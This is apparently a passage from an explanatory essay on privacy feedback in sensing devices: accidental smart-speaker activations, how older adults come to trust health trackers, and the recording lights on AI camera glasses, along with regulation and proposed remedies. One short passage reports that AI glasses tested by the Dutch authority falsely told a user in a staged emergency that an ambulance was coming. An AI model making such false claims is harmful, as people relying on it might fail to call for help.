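Logs from other homes suggest a similar amount of confusion. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that 17% of log entries for Google Home and 11% for Alexa were either requests the device hadn't understood or conversation it had misheard as a command. The two devices log errors differently, so these figures don't show which was more accurate.

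By a rough estimate, owners miss many of these incidents. If a speaker makes three recordings a day and each has an 11% chance of being accidental, the chance of at least one accidental recording in a week is 1 − 0.89<sup>21</sup>, or about 91%. Three a day is a low guess, because the median Google Home owner in Mozilla's logs gave ten commands on a day of use. So nearly all of the 17 owners who kept diaries should have had an accidental activation that week. Only six reported any, even though Lau and colleagues had asked everyone to write them down.

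The estimate combines different people and devices, and it treats the recordings as independent, although accidental activations probably cluster in certain homes. Some owners may also have noticed an activation and not reported it. But the gap is large, and an owner in the kitchen can't see the speaker light up in the living room. The six who did notice found the incidents funny. In the survey, accidental activations were a frequent reason for concern among the 28.3% who had ever worried about their speaker's privacy, and one participant had turned on a beep that sounded whenever the device started listening.

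In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) measured mistaken activations without relying on anyone to notice them, by playing television shows to popular smart speakers. Over two rounds of 134 hours, they observed rates as high as 0.95 an hour. TechRadar's *Your smart speaker could be listening in on your conversations by accident* gives a figure of up to 19 a day, which comes from preliminary results that the team replaced in July 2020 after improving its analysis.

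Such tests find activations that a diary would miss, but they don't show how often people in a real home would have noticed the light or minded the recording. Television dialogue also differs from family conversation, and a speaker exposed to two hours of talk a day has fewer chances to activate by mistake than one beside a television that is always on.

All these rates describe devices from 2020 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how often current ones activate by mistake. Owners' control over their recordings has also changed. Amazon and Google now let people have recordings deleted automatically after a set time, an idea most participants in the 2019 survey welcomed. But in March 2025, Amazon withdrew a setting that had let owners of some Echo models keep their voice recordings off its servers.

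When Malkin and colleagues ran their survey in February 2019, the public did not yet know that Amazon employed people to transcribe some recordings. For 31.3% of the recordings they heard, participants considered review by an employee unacceptable, compared with 15.3% for review by a computer program. A light on the speaker could not have shown them whether a person or a program was reviewing a recording.

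An always-on assistant with no wake word can still store or act on something that nobody meant for it, as when a "Sure" became a calendar entry. Such mistakes are comparable to mishearing a wake word but would be harder to count, because a researcher would have to ask the people involved what they had meant.

### One speaker, several people

Laboratory participants usually have a device to themselves, whereas anyone in the room can use a living-room speaker. In the survey, 32.4% of the recordings were mainly of someone else in the household and 4.3% were of a guest. The account owner could play back all of them.

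Some owners reviewed what other people had said to the speaker. One owner in the diary study checked what house sitters had asked it while he was away, and called this "a little voyeuristic". Another liked to listen to old recordings of his children and wanted to keep them forever. The speaker gave these owners more information but did not show the people they were listening to that they were doing so, which is a failure of accountability in Bellotti and Edwards's terms.

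The people who knew least about the controls were often those who hadn't set up the speaker. The diary study included only two such people, and both were among the three who had never noticed the mute button. One of them felt that the device favored her husband's phone over hers. The survey covered only people who controlled the account, so its figures probably overstate how well people in these homes understood the speaker overall.

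Owners were more protective of other people than of themselves. Of those who wanted to delete something, 13.5% gave a child's voice as a reason and 7.7% a guest's. A log that flagged unfamiliar voices might help owners protect others, but the software would have to recognize voices, a further inference that guests might not want.

### When a busy display looks like a capable sensor

People who wear health trackers may have plenty of feedback to interpret, unlike many speaker owners, and they can draw the wrong conclusions from it. *Wearing Trust* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 31 people in China aged 61 to 76 who had all used a health tracker or similar device for at least four months. The interviewers asked how they decided whether to believe the device.

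Participants couldn't see how accurate the sensors were, how much data was missing or when the device was likely to fail, so they relied on what they could see. They took curves, charts and several simultaneous readings as signs that the device was doing a lot of analysis. One participant said that an earlier device, which showed only a heart rate, had felt "empty", and suspected that it made up the number. This participant trusted a newer device with graphs more, but admitted to not really understanding the graphs.

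Fast updates had a similar effect. Another participant saw the display change after a few steps and felt the device was monitoring constantly. Devices that updated more slowly seemed not to be calculating at all. Automatic reminders made a device seem to be thinking on its wearer's behalf, and the label "AI sleep analysis" made a device seem more advanced. Drivers in the experiment by Kirmayr and colleagues trusted the in-car assistant slightly more when it gave updates, although it was no more competent.

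These inferences are understandable but unreliable. A watch could take a reading every ten seconds but redraw its graph every second, so nine out of ten updates would contain no new measurement. The wearer would see more activity than on a watch that took a reading every five seconds and redrew its graph only after each one, even though the second watch would be sensing twice as often.

People who take a changing display as a sign of sensing may also make the opposite mistake and assume that a device with a still display is doing nothing. Glasses that listen all afternoon but speak only once would then seem far less active than they are. Meng and colleagues did not study this, but their participants' suspicions about slow devices suggest it.

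Over time, interview participants developed a better test by comparing the device's readings with what they felt in their own bodies. One believed a poor sleep score only on days when it matched how tired they felt. Another found the readings convincing while running but sometimes strange while sitting, and so trusted the device more during runs. The homeowner checks her thermostat the same way.

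Checking a reading against one's own senses works less well for a body than for a room. High blood pressure, which some participants had, usually causes no symptoms, so a wearer who believes only the readings she can feel would dismiss a correct warning. A score can also influence how a wearer interprets a vague feeling. Someone who has just read that she slept badly may well decide that she is tired and take this as proof that the device was right.

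Participants also judged the sensors by things that had little to do with sensing. They took a tight strap, a slow screen or a lost connection as a sign that the device was badly made and that they shouldn't fully trust its data. This inference was partly sound, because a lost connection can cause gaps in the data. One participant, by contrast, was willing to wear a heavier device because they expected its sensors to be more sensitive.

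The interviews can't show how common any of this is, because Meng and colleagues recruited a small group through local networks and give no counts. They also didn't test the devices, so the tracker whose simple display felt empty may have been less accurate. Separating the effect of the display from that of the sensor would take an experiment in which people wear trackers that differ only in whether the screen is plain or elaborate. Participants were also recalling past impressions, and liking a new device may have made them remember an old one less favorably.

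Meng and colleagues suggest that devices show the evidence people need when they are judging a reading. A tracker could show how well it is touching the skin, how many hours of the night it measured, or that a result is uncertain. It could also show whether an alert rests on clinical evidence or is only a general wellness tip. Nobody has tested these ideas with older users, and adding an indicator of signal quality risks making the display look busier and the device more capable, even when the signal is poor.

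## Recording lights on camera glasses and the people being filmed

The wearer of a health tracker can at least compare its readings with how she feels, but a stranger sitting opposite someone wearing camera glasses has only a small light on the frame to tell him whether he is being recorded. He cannot check a display or log, and he may not know that the glasses contain a camera.

### One light, two audiences

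Someone who films with a phone has to hold it up, so people nearby can usually see what she is doing. With glasses, a tap on the frame or a few quiet words can start a recording, so the recording light replaces the raised phone as the sign of filming.

The light signals to bystanders that the camera is capturing, so they can turn away or object. It also makes the wearer answerable, since anyone who sees it knows what she is doing and whom to ask. Bellotti and Edwards wanted this kind of disclosure of identity and action. The light can work even if most people never look, because a wearer who thinks somebody might notice has a reason to ask permission first. But if she learns that nobody notices, she no longer has that reason.

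Considerate wearers may then have to explain the camera themselves. For *In Focus, Out of Privacy* (2024), Bhardwaj and colleagues interviewed people who wore camera glasses. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of them thought about bystanders but met practical obstacles when they tried to act on their concern. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality*, which also summarizes the interviews, notes that the glasses' sleek design adds to the difficulty because it often hides the camera. The interviewees' accounts are good evidence that wearers feel responsible for a signal they don't trust, but not of how many bystanders miss it.

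### What each side thinks of the light

Wang and colleagues surveyed 525 people in mainland China, 232 as wearers of camera glasses and 293 as bystanders. Many of the "wearers" were only potential buyers, since just 23.3% had ever used such glasses. Before answering, everyone saw photographs of where the recording light is and read an explanation of what it means.

Even so, only 41.3% of bystanders and 35.3% of wearers considered the light sufficient, a difference that could be chance. Their complaints were also similar:

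| Complaint about the light | Bystanders | Wearers |
|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to overlook | 41.6% | 43.1% |
| Invisible in bright surroundings | 38.6% | 34.1% |
| Meaningless to people who don't know it | 37.5% | 43.5% |
| Easy to block on purpose | 41.3% | 30.6% |

When the survey asked which other signals people would like, only 6.1% of bystanders and 18.5% of wearers thought the light was enough by itself, far fewer than had called it sufficient. Some people apparently accept the light until they see a list of alternatives, so neither set of answers is a firm measure of satisfaction. Both may also overstate how satisfied people would be on the street, where nobody explains the light in advance.

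The survey also described six scenes, from a travel video in the street to a workout video in a gym full of strangers. Wearers on average rated recording as reasonable in all six, though only just in the gym (4.17 out of 7), where bystanders were most concerned (5.46). Depending on the scene, 65% to 90% of bystanders said they would do something about the recording. Avoiding the camera was the most common choice, and 26% to 51% said they would ask the wearer to stop. Bystanders can only respond in these ways if they know they are being recorded. The survey told them about the recording, but people near real camera glasses may not notice a dim light.

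Bystanders also wanted more say over consent and sharing than wearers were willing to give them, especially in the gym. No recording indicator can resolve that disagreement. In follow-up interviews, one owner of camera glasses asked, "What's the point of awareness? I know, but can I stop it?"

Many people are open to wearing camera glasses but don't want to be filmed with them. In a representative German survey, 43% of respondents had used smart glasses or would like to, 76% did not want others to record them with such glasses, and 82% thought it important to mark recording clearly (Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from an industry association). The first two figures add up to 119%, so at least 19% of respondents gave both answers.

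### How visible the light is

Hamburg's data protection authority examined the first-generation Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer, a 2023 model, and published its report on September 10, 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the investigators found that the recording light was essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight, and that it worked only for people who stood close and looked straight at the frame.

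During video recording, the light on the first-generation glasses alternates between dim and bright, while the light on the second generation alternates between off and bright. The investigators found the second pattern, which has stronger contrast, somewhat easier to see.

The Dutch data protection authority tested six pairs of AI camera glasses in September and October. *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026) reports that only one had a light that stood out from some distance in everyday conditions. Most of the others used a white light, and some lights were too dim or did not blink. In November, the authority advised consumers not to buy general-purpose models for now. It didn't name the six pairs because they were only a sample, according to Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026), so buyers and bystanders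 can't tell which pair had the noticeable light.

The Dutch tests found problems for wearers too. One pair of glasses recorded without its user noticing. In a staged emergency, another user asked for advice on resuscitation, and the glasses replied several times that an ambulance was on its way, although nobody had called one. A person who believed this might not call for help.

Both authorities judged the light itself and did not count how many passersby noticed it. The investigators knew where to look and what to look for, so an ordinary passerby would presumably be less likely to notice the light. The best available figure for unprepared people comes from the webcam experiment, in which participants sat indoors in front of the light and roughly one in four noticed and understood it.

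### When someone covers the light

Some wearers hide the light deliberately. In July 2026, Meta said its glasses would disable the camera when they detected that someone had covered, modified or damaged the light. It also began removing advertisements for services that disable the light, according to Biometric Update's *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta's privacy safeguards and AI ambitions*.

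This protection had a gap because the glasses checked for a covered light only when a recording began. In late August, Meta's head of wearables, Alex Himmel, announced an update that closed the gap and acknowledged that Meta would probably need further updates (Schenck, 2026, *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole*). An independent test in September confirmed that the glasses no longer record with the light covered (TechRadar's *'Not easily visible… particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight'*). Separately from this timing problem, the Hamburg investigators had found coverings that hid the light without triggering the sensor.

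The Dutch results suggest the problem extends beyond one company. Five of the six pairs kept recording after testers covered the light, although the manufacturers had said this should be impossible. Meta's glasses may have been the exception, the tested pair may not have had the update, or Meta's glasses may not have been in the sample at all. It's impossible to tell without the names of the glasses tested.

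Google announced similar protections in November for the glasses it is launching with Samsung. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*, describes sensors that are supposed to block photos and video if someone covers or tampers with the light. Wearers must agree not to cover the light, record people without permission, or record in sensitive places. Google may disable the glasses of anyone who breaks these terms, but it has to learn about the violation first, and the person best placed to report it may never have known about the recording.

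Pogorelec notes that the tamper detection is so far a design intention and advises companies to test it before allowing the glasses near sensitive material. The Dutch tests support that advice.

Better cover detection makes it more likely that the light is visible during a recording but not that anyone looks at it.

### Camera on, light off

The recording light may be off while the camera is working, even if nobody has covered it. The Hamburg investigators found that when a wearer talks to the AI about her surroundings, the light glows only dimly on Meta's first-generation glasses and stays off on the second generation. Meta's own documents describe AI modes in which the camera works with the light off, according to Knake (2026) in *Meta's AI Modes Record Without the LED. Should Germany's Regulator Reconsider?*.

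Google's light also turns on only for photos and videos meant for the gallery. For other images, Google relies on privacy protections instead of the light. When a wearer asks Gemini about a scene, the glasses are designed to redact bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the image. Google says it doesn't keep these images in the wearer's Gemini history or use them for AI training or ad targeting.

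There is a reasonable case for this choice. Bitkom's guide distinguishes between using a camera to perform a function and recording, and the risks are different. A stored video can spread, whereas a frame discarded after the system reads a street sign probably won't. If the light came on for every frame, it would stay lit all day on glasses whose cameras run all day, and people might soon stop noticing it.

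But bystanders can't see which of the two is happening. A discarded image can also do harm, because the system may have kept what it inferred from it. Face redaction would prevent some of this, though a person may still be identifiable from a name badge or distinctive clothing, two of the clues the Hamburg authority mentions.

For the person across the table, what matters is how much an unlit frame should reassure him. Let *a* be the chance that the camera is active, *q* the share of active use in which the light comes on, and *n* the chance that he notices and understands it. If the light never comes on by mistake, the chance that the camera is active even though he has noticed nothing is

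*a* × (1 − *qn*) / (1 − *aqn*)

Suppose *a* is 20%, half of all camera use involves the light, and *n* is 25%, about what the webcam experiment found. The first two numbers are invented. If he sees no light, he should lower his estimate only from 20% to 18%. If *n* rises to 90%, the estimate falls to 12%. If the light also comes on for every use, it falls to about 2%. Even with a brighter light, seeing no light is therefore much less reassuring if the camera can work without it.

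### Who is answerable in law

German authorities disagree about whether the light makes recording noticeable enough. German law bans devices that are especially suited to covert recording. The Federal Network Agency, which enforces the ban, sees no grounds for applying it to smart glasses because their lights make recording noticeable (Nicolaus, 2026, *Debatte um Smart Glasses*). Hamburg's data protection authority considers the light so hard to notice that using the glasses is permissible only in exceptional cases (Reuter, 2026, *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*).

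The two authorities apply different laws, which may explain part of their disagreement. A light could be enough to distinguish a consumer product from a spy camera but not enough to inform the people in front of it. The authorities also seem to disagree about how visible the light is, and Hamburg's tests are the better evidence on that point. When Knake asked the Federal Network Agency about the AI modes that leave the light off, the agency said it could not currently provide an assessment.

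In Hamburg's view, the wearer is legally responsible for what she captures, separately from any responsibility Meta has. If she relies on consent, bystanders must receive a clear signal before the processing begins. A dim light doesn't meet this requirement, so she would also have to, for example, announce the recording aloud or wear a visible sign.

This is a demand for feedforward, but a recording indicator gives only confirmation. The difference matters most for photographs. The light on the first-generation glasses flashes for about a second when the wearer takes one, so a bystander who sees the flash learns of the photograph too late to object. A brighter light would not solve this. Turning the light on a few seconds before capture might, as in Vermeulen's slow-motion feedback, but the wearer would lose the spontaneous pictures that many people presumably buy the glasses for.

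Wearers may not know they have this responsibility. In November, a federation of German consumer organizations sued Ray-Ban, arguing that the company's online shop doesn't tell buyers before the sale that they may be legally responsible for data about other people. The federation also began proceedings against Meta, partly because it considers a small blinking white light inadequate in public places.

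The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's state governments, has proposed extending the ban to any device technically capable of recording unnoticed. The proposal is not yet law. Under it, a manufacturer could no longer comply just by adding a light. One obvious difficulty is that a phone in a shirt pocket can also record unnoticed.

The Bundesrat would make an exception for people who use the glasses as assistive technology. Hamburg also accepts that blind and visually impaired wearers may sometimes have an interest that outweighs a bystander's, partly because a cane or guide dog often makes them recognizable. That reasoning is only partly convincing, since a cane shows that its owner is blind but not that she is wearing a camera. But the glasses do help these wearers, and an outright ban would take that help away.

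In July, South Korea's privacy commission met Samsung before the release of the company's camera glasses to discuss a light or sound that would alert people nearby when the camera was on.

### Louder and brighter signals

In a second study by Wang and colleagues, ten researchers and designers and ten owners of camera glasses met in pairs to judge 12 remedies. Participants saw descriptions, pictures and mock-ups, and rated each remedy from 1 to 7.

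One was a ring of lights around the lens, with different colors for video, AI use and livestreaming. Owners rated its effectiveness at 5.7, and the researchers rated it 3.9. Both groups still mostly chose it for public places, because more elaborate designs seemed impractical in a crowd. The colors would fill today's gap in signaling AI use, but passersby would have to know what each color means, and even smart speaker owners don't know most of their own device's light patterns.

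People can hear a sound wherever they are looking. In the large survey, sound was the most popular addition to the light, chosen by 71.7% of bystanders and 58.6% of wearers. The people who discussed it at length were less enthusiastic. One owner thought a loud voice interrupting a photograph would be awkward. A sound may also be less effective than people expect, since most participants in *Aware* missed a camera's shutter sound.

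*Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* focuses on bystanders who are distracted or momentarily can't see or hear well. Four pairs of people familiar with the subject sketched ideas for indicators, which the researchers reduced to five designs. Seven students then read descriptions of the designs and rated how useful each would be in eight scenes. In half of the scenes, they had to imagine being absorbed in something, such as an exam or a form at the bank.

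The students rated the two designs that relied only on a screen on the front of the device poorly. In six of the eight scenes, they rated a notification on the bystander's phone highest, sent when the wearer looks at that person while recording. A light with a tone that grows louder was rated higher when the students imagined being distracted (3.9, up from 2.7). With seven raters whose answers varied widely, that increase could easily be due to chance. The researchers had calculated that they needed 28 participants, and they did no significance tests.

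The favorite design also has a privacy drawback. To alert the right phone, the system has to work out which phone belongs to the person in view, so it would have more information about bystanders than ordinary camera glasses do.

### Shutters, refusals and automatic protection

When a shutter is closed, anyone who can see the lens knows that the camera can't record, without having to trust the software as they would with a status light. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* reports that participants in research on body-worn cameras strongly preferred shutters to status lights for this reason (Koelle, Wolf and Boll, 2018, *Beyond LED status lights*). But a shutter doesn't cover the microphones, and an open one shows only that recording is possible.

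Koelle, Wallbaum and colleagues (2019) tested a different kind of indicator outside the laboratory, a screen that displays the camera's image. Unlike a light or a shutter, it shows bystanders whether they are in the frame. They also examined the weaknesses of their trial, including how being in a study affected people's behavior and how realistic the prototype was. Appearance may be a larger obstacle for glasses. One owner in the study by Wang and colleagues said that an outward-facing display would spoil the look so much that he wouldn't buy them.

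Other remedies let bystanders refuse. The camera might stop when it detects a raised palm, or the wearer's glasses might send a permission request to each person's phone. Participants thought requests would protect privacy well (researchers rated them 5.6 and owners 5.8), but owners rated their convenience at only 2.6. One pointed out that at a tourist site he might have to negotiate with 100 people for one picture. None of the owners chose gestures for public places, and some participants objected that gestures make the person on camera responsible for preventing the intrusion. People also have to know about the camera before they can gesture to it, so gestures don't help those who miss or misunderstand the light.

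Automatic protections don't require bystanders to do anything. Researchers and owners gave their highest ratings for privacy protection to glasses that switch off recording in places such as changing rooms (6.8 and 6.0). They gave lower ratings to blurring the faces of people who haven't agreed to appear (5.6 and 5.4). Participants saw technical problems with both. Satellite positioning can't tell one floor of a building from another. One owner, whose glasses already ran out of power after four ten-minute videos, expected blurring to drain the battery even faster. The software may also blur the wrong person, since the person in the middle of the picture isn't always the intended subject.

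Automatic protection is also the least intelligible remedy. People whose faces the glasses blur see no sign of it, and may feel just as uncomfortable as they would without it.

| Remedy | Who notices it | Who or what can defeat it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter or blinking light | People nearby who look at the frame | Sunlight, distance, a wearer who covers it | Regulators' tests of visibility, but no count of bystanders who noticed |
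| Sound | People within earshot, including those looking away | Noise, headphones, a wearer who disables it | Preferred in the survey by Wang and colleagues; a low noticing rate in *Aware* |
| Phone notification | People with a compatible phone and the right settings | Phone makers that don't support it, a silenced phone | Ratings of written descriptions by seven students |
| Shutter | People who can see the lens | A wearer who leaves it open | Stated preferences in research by Koelle and colleagues |
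| Refusal by gesture | People who already know about the camera | Glasses that ignore the gesture | Ratings by 20 people, mostly unfavorable for public places |
| Face redaction | Nobody at the scene | Missed faces, other identifying details | Favorable ratings by the same 20 people; Google's description of its design |
| Shutoff by location | The wearer, when recording stops | Poor positioning, places missing from the list | The highest ratings for protection from the same 20 people |

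Most of this evidence records what people like, which can be a poor guide to what works. The location shutoff may deserve its high rating, but no one in the study tested whether it prevents filming in a changing room.

Wang and colleagues propose varying the remedy by place, with lights in the street, spoken announcements or agreed preferences in an office, and automatic shutoff in a gym's changing room. This matches participants' preferences, but nobody has built it yet. The glasses would have to sense more to choose a remedy, for instance by estimating how crowded a place is. Bystanders would also have to know the rule for each place. Someone used to hearing an announcement at work might take silence in a café to mean the camera was off.
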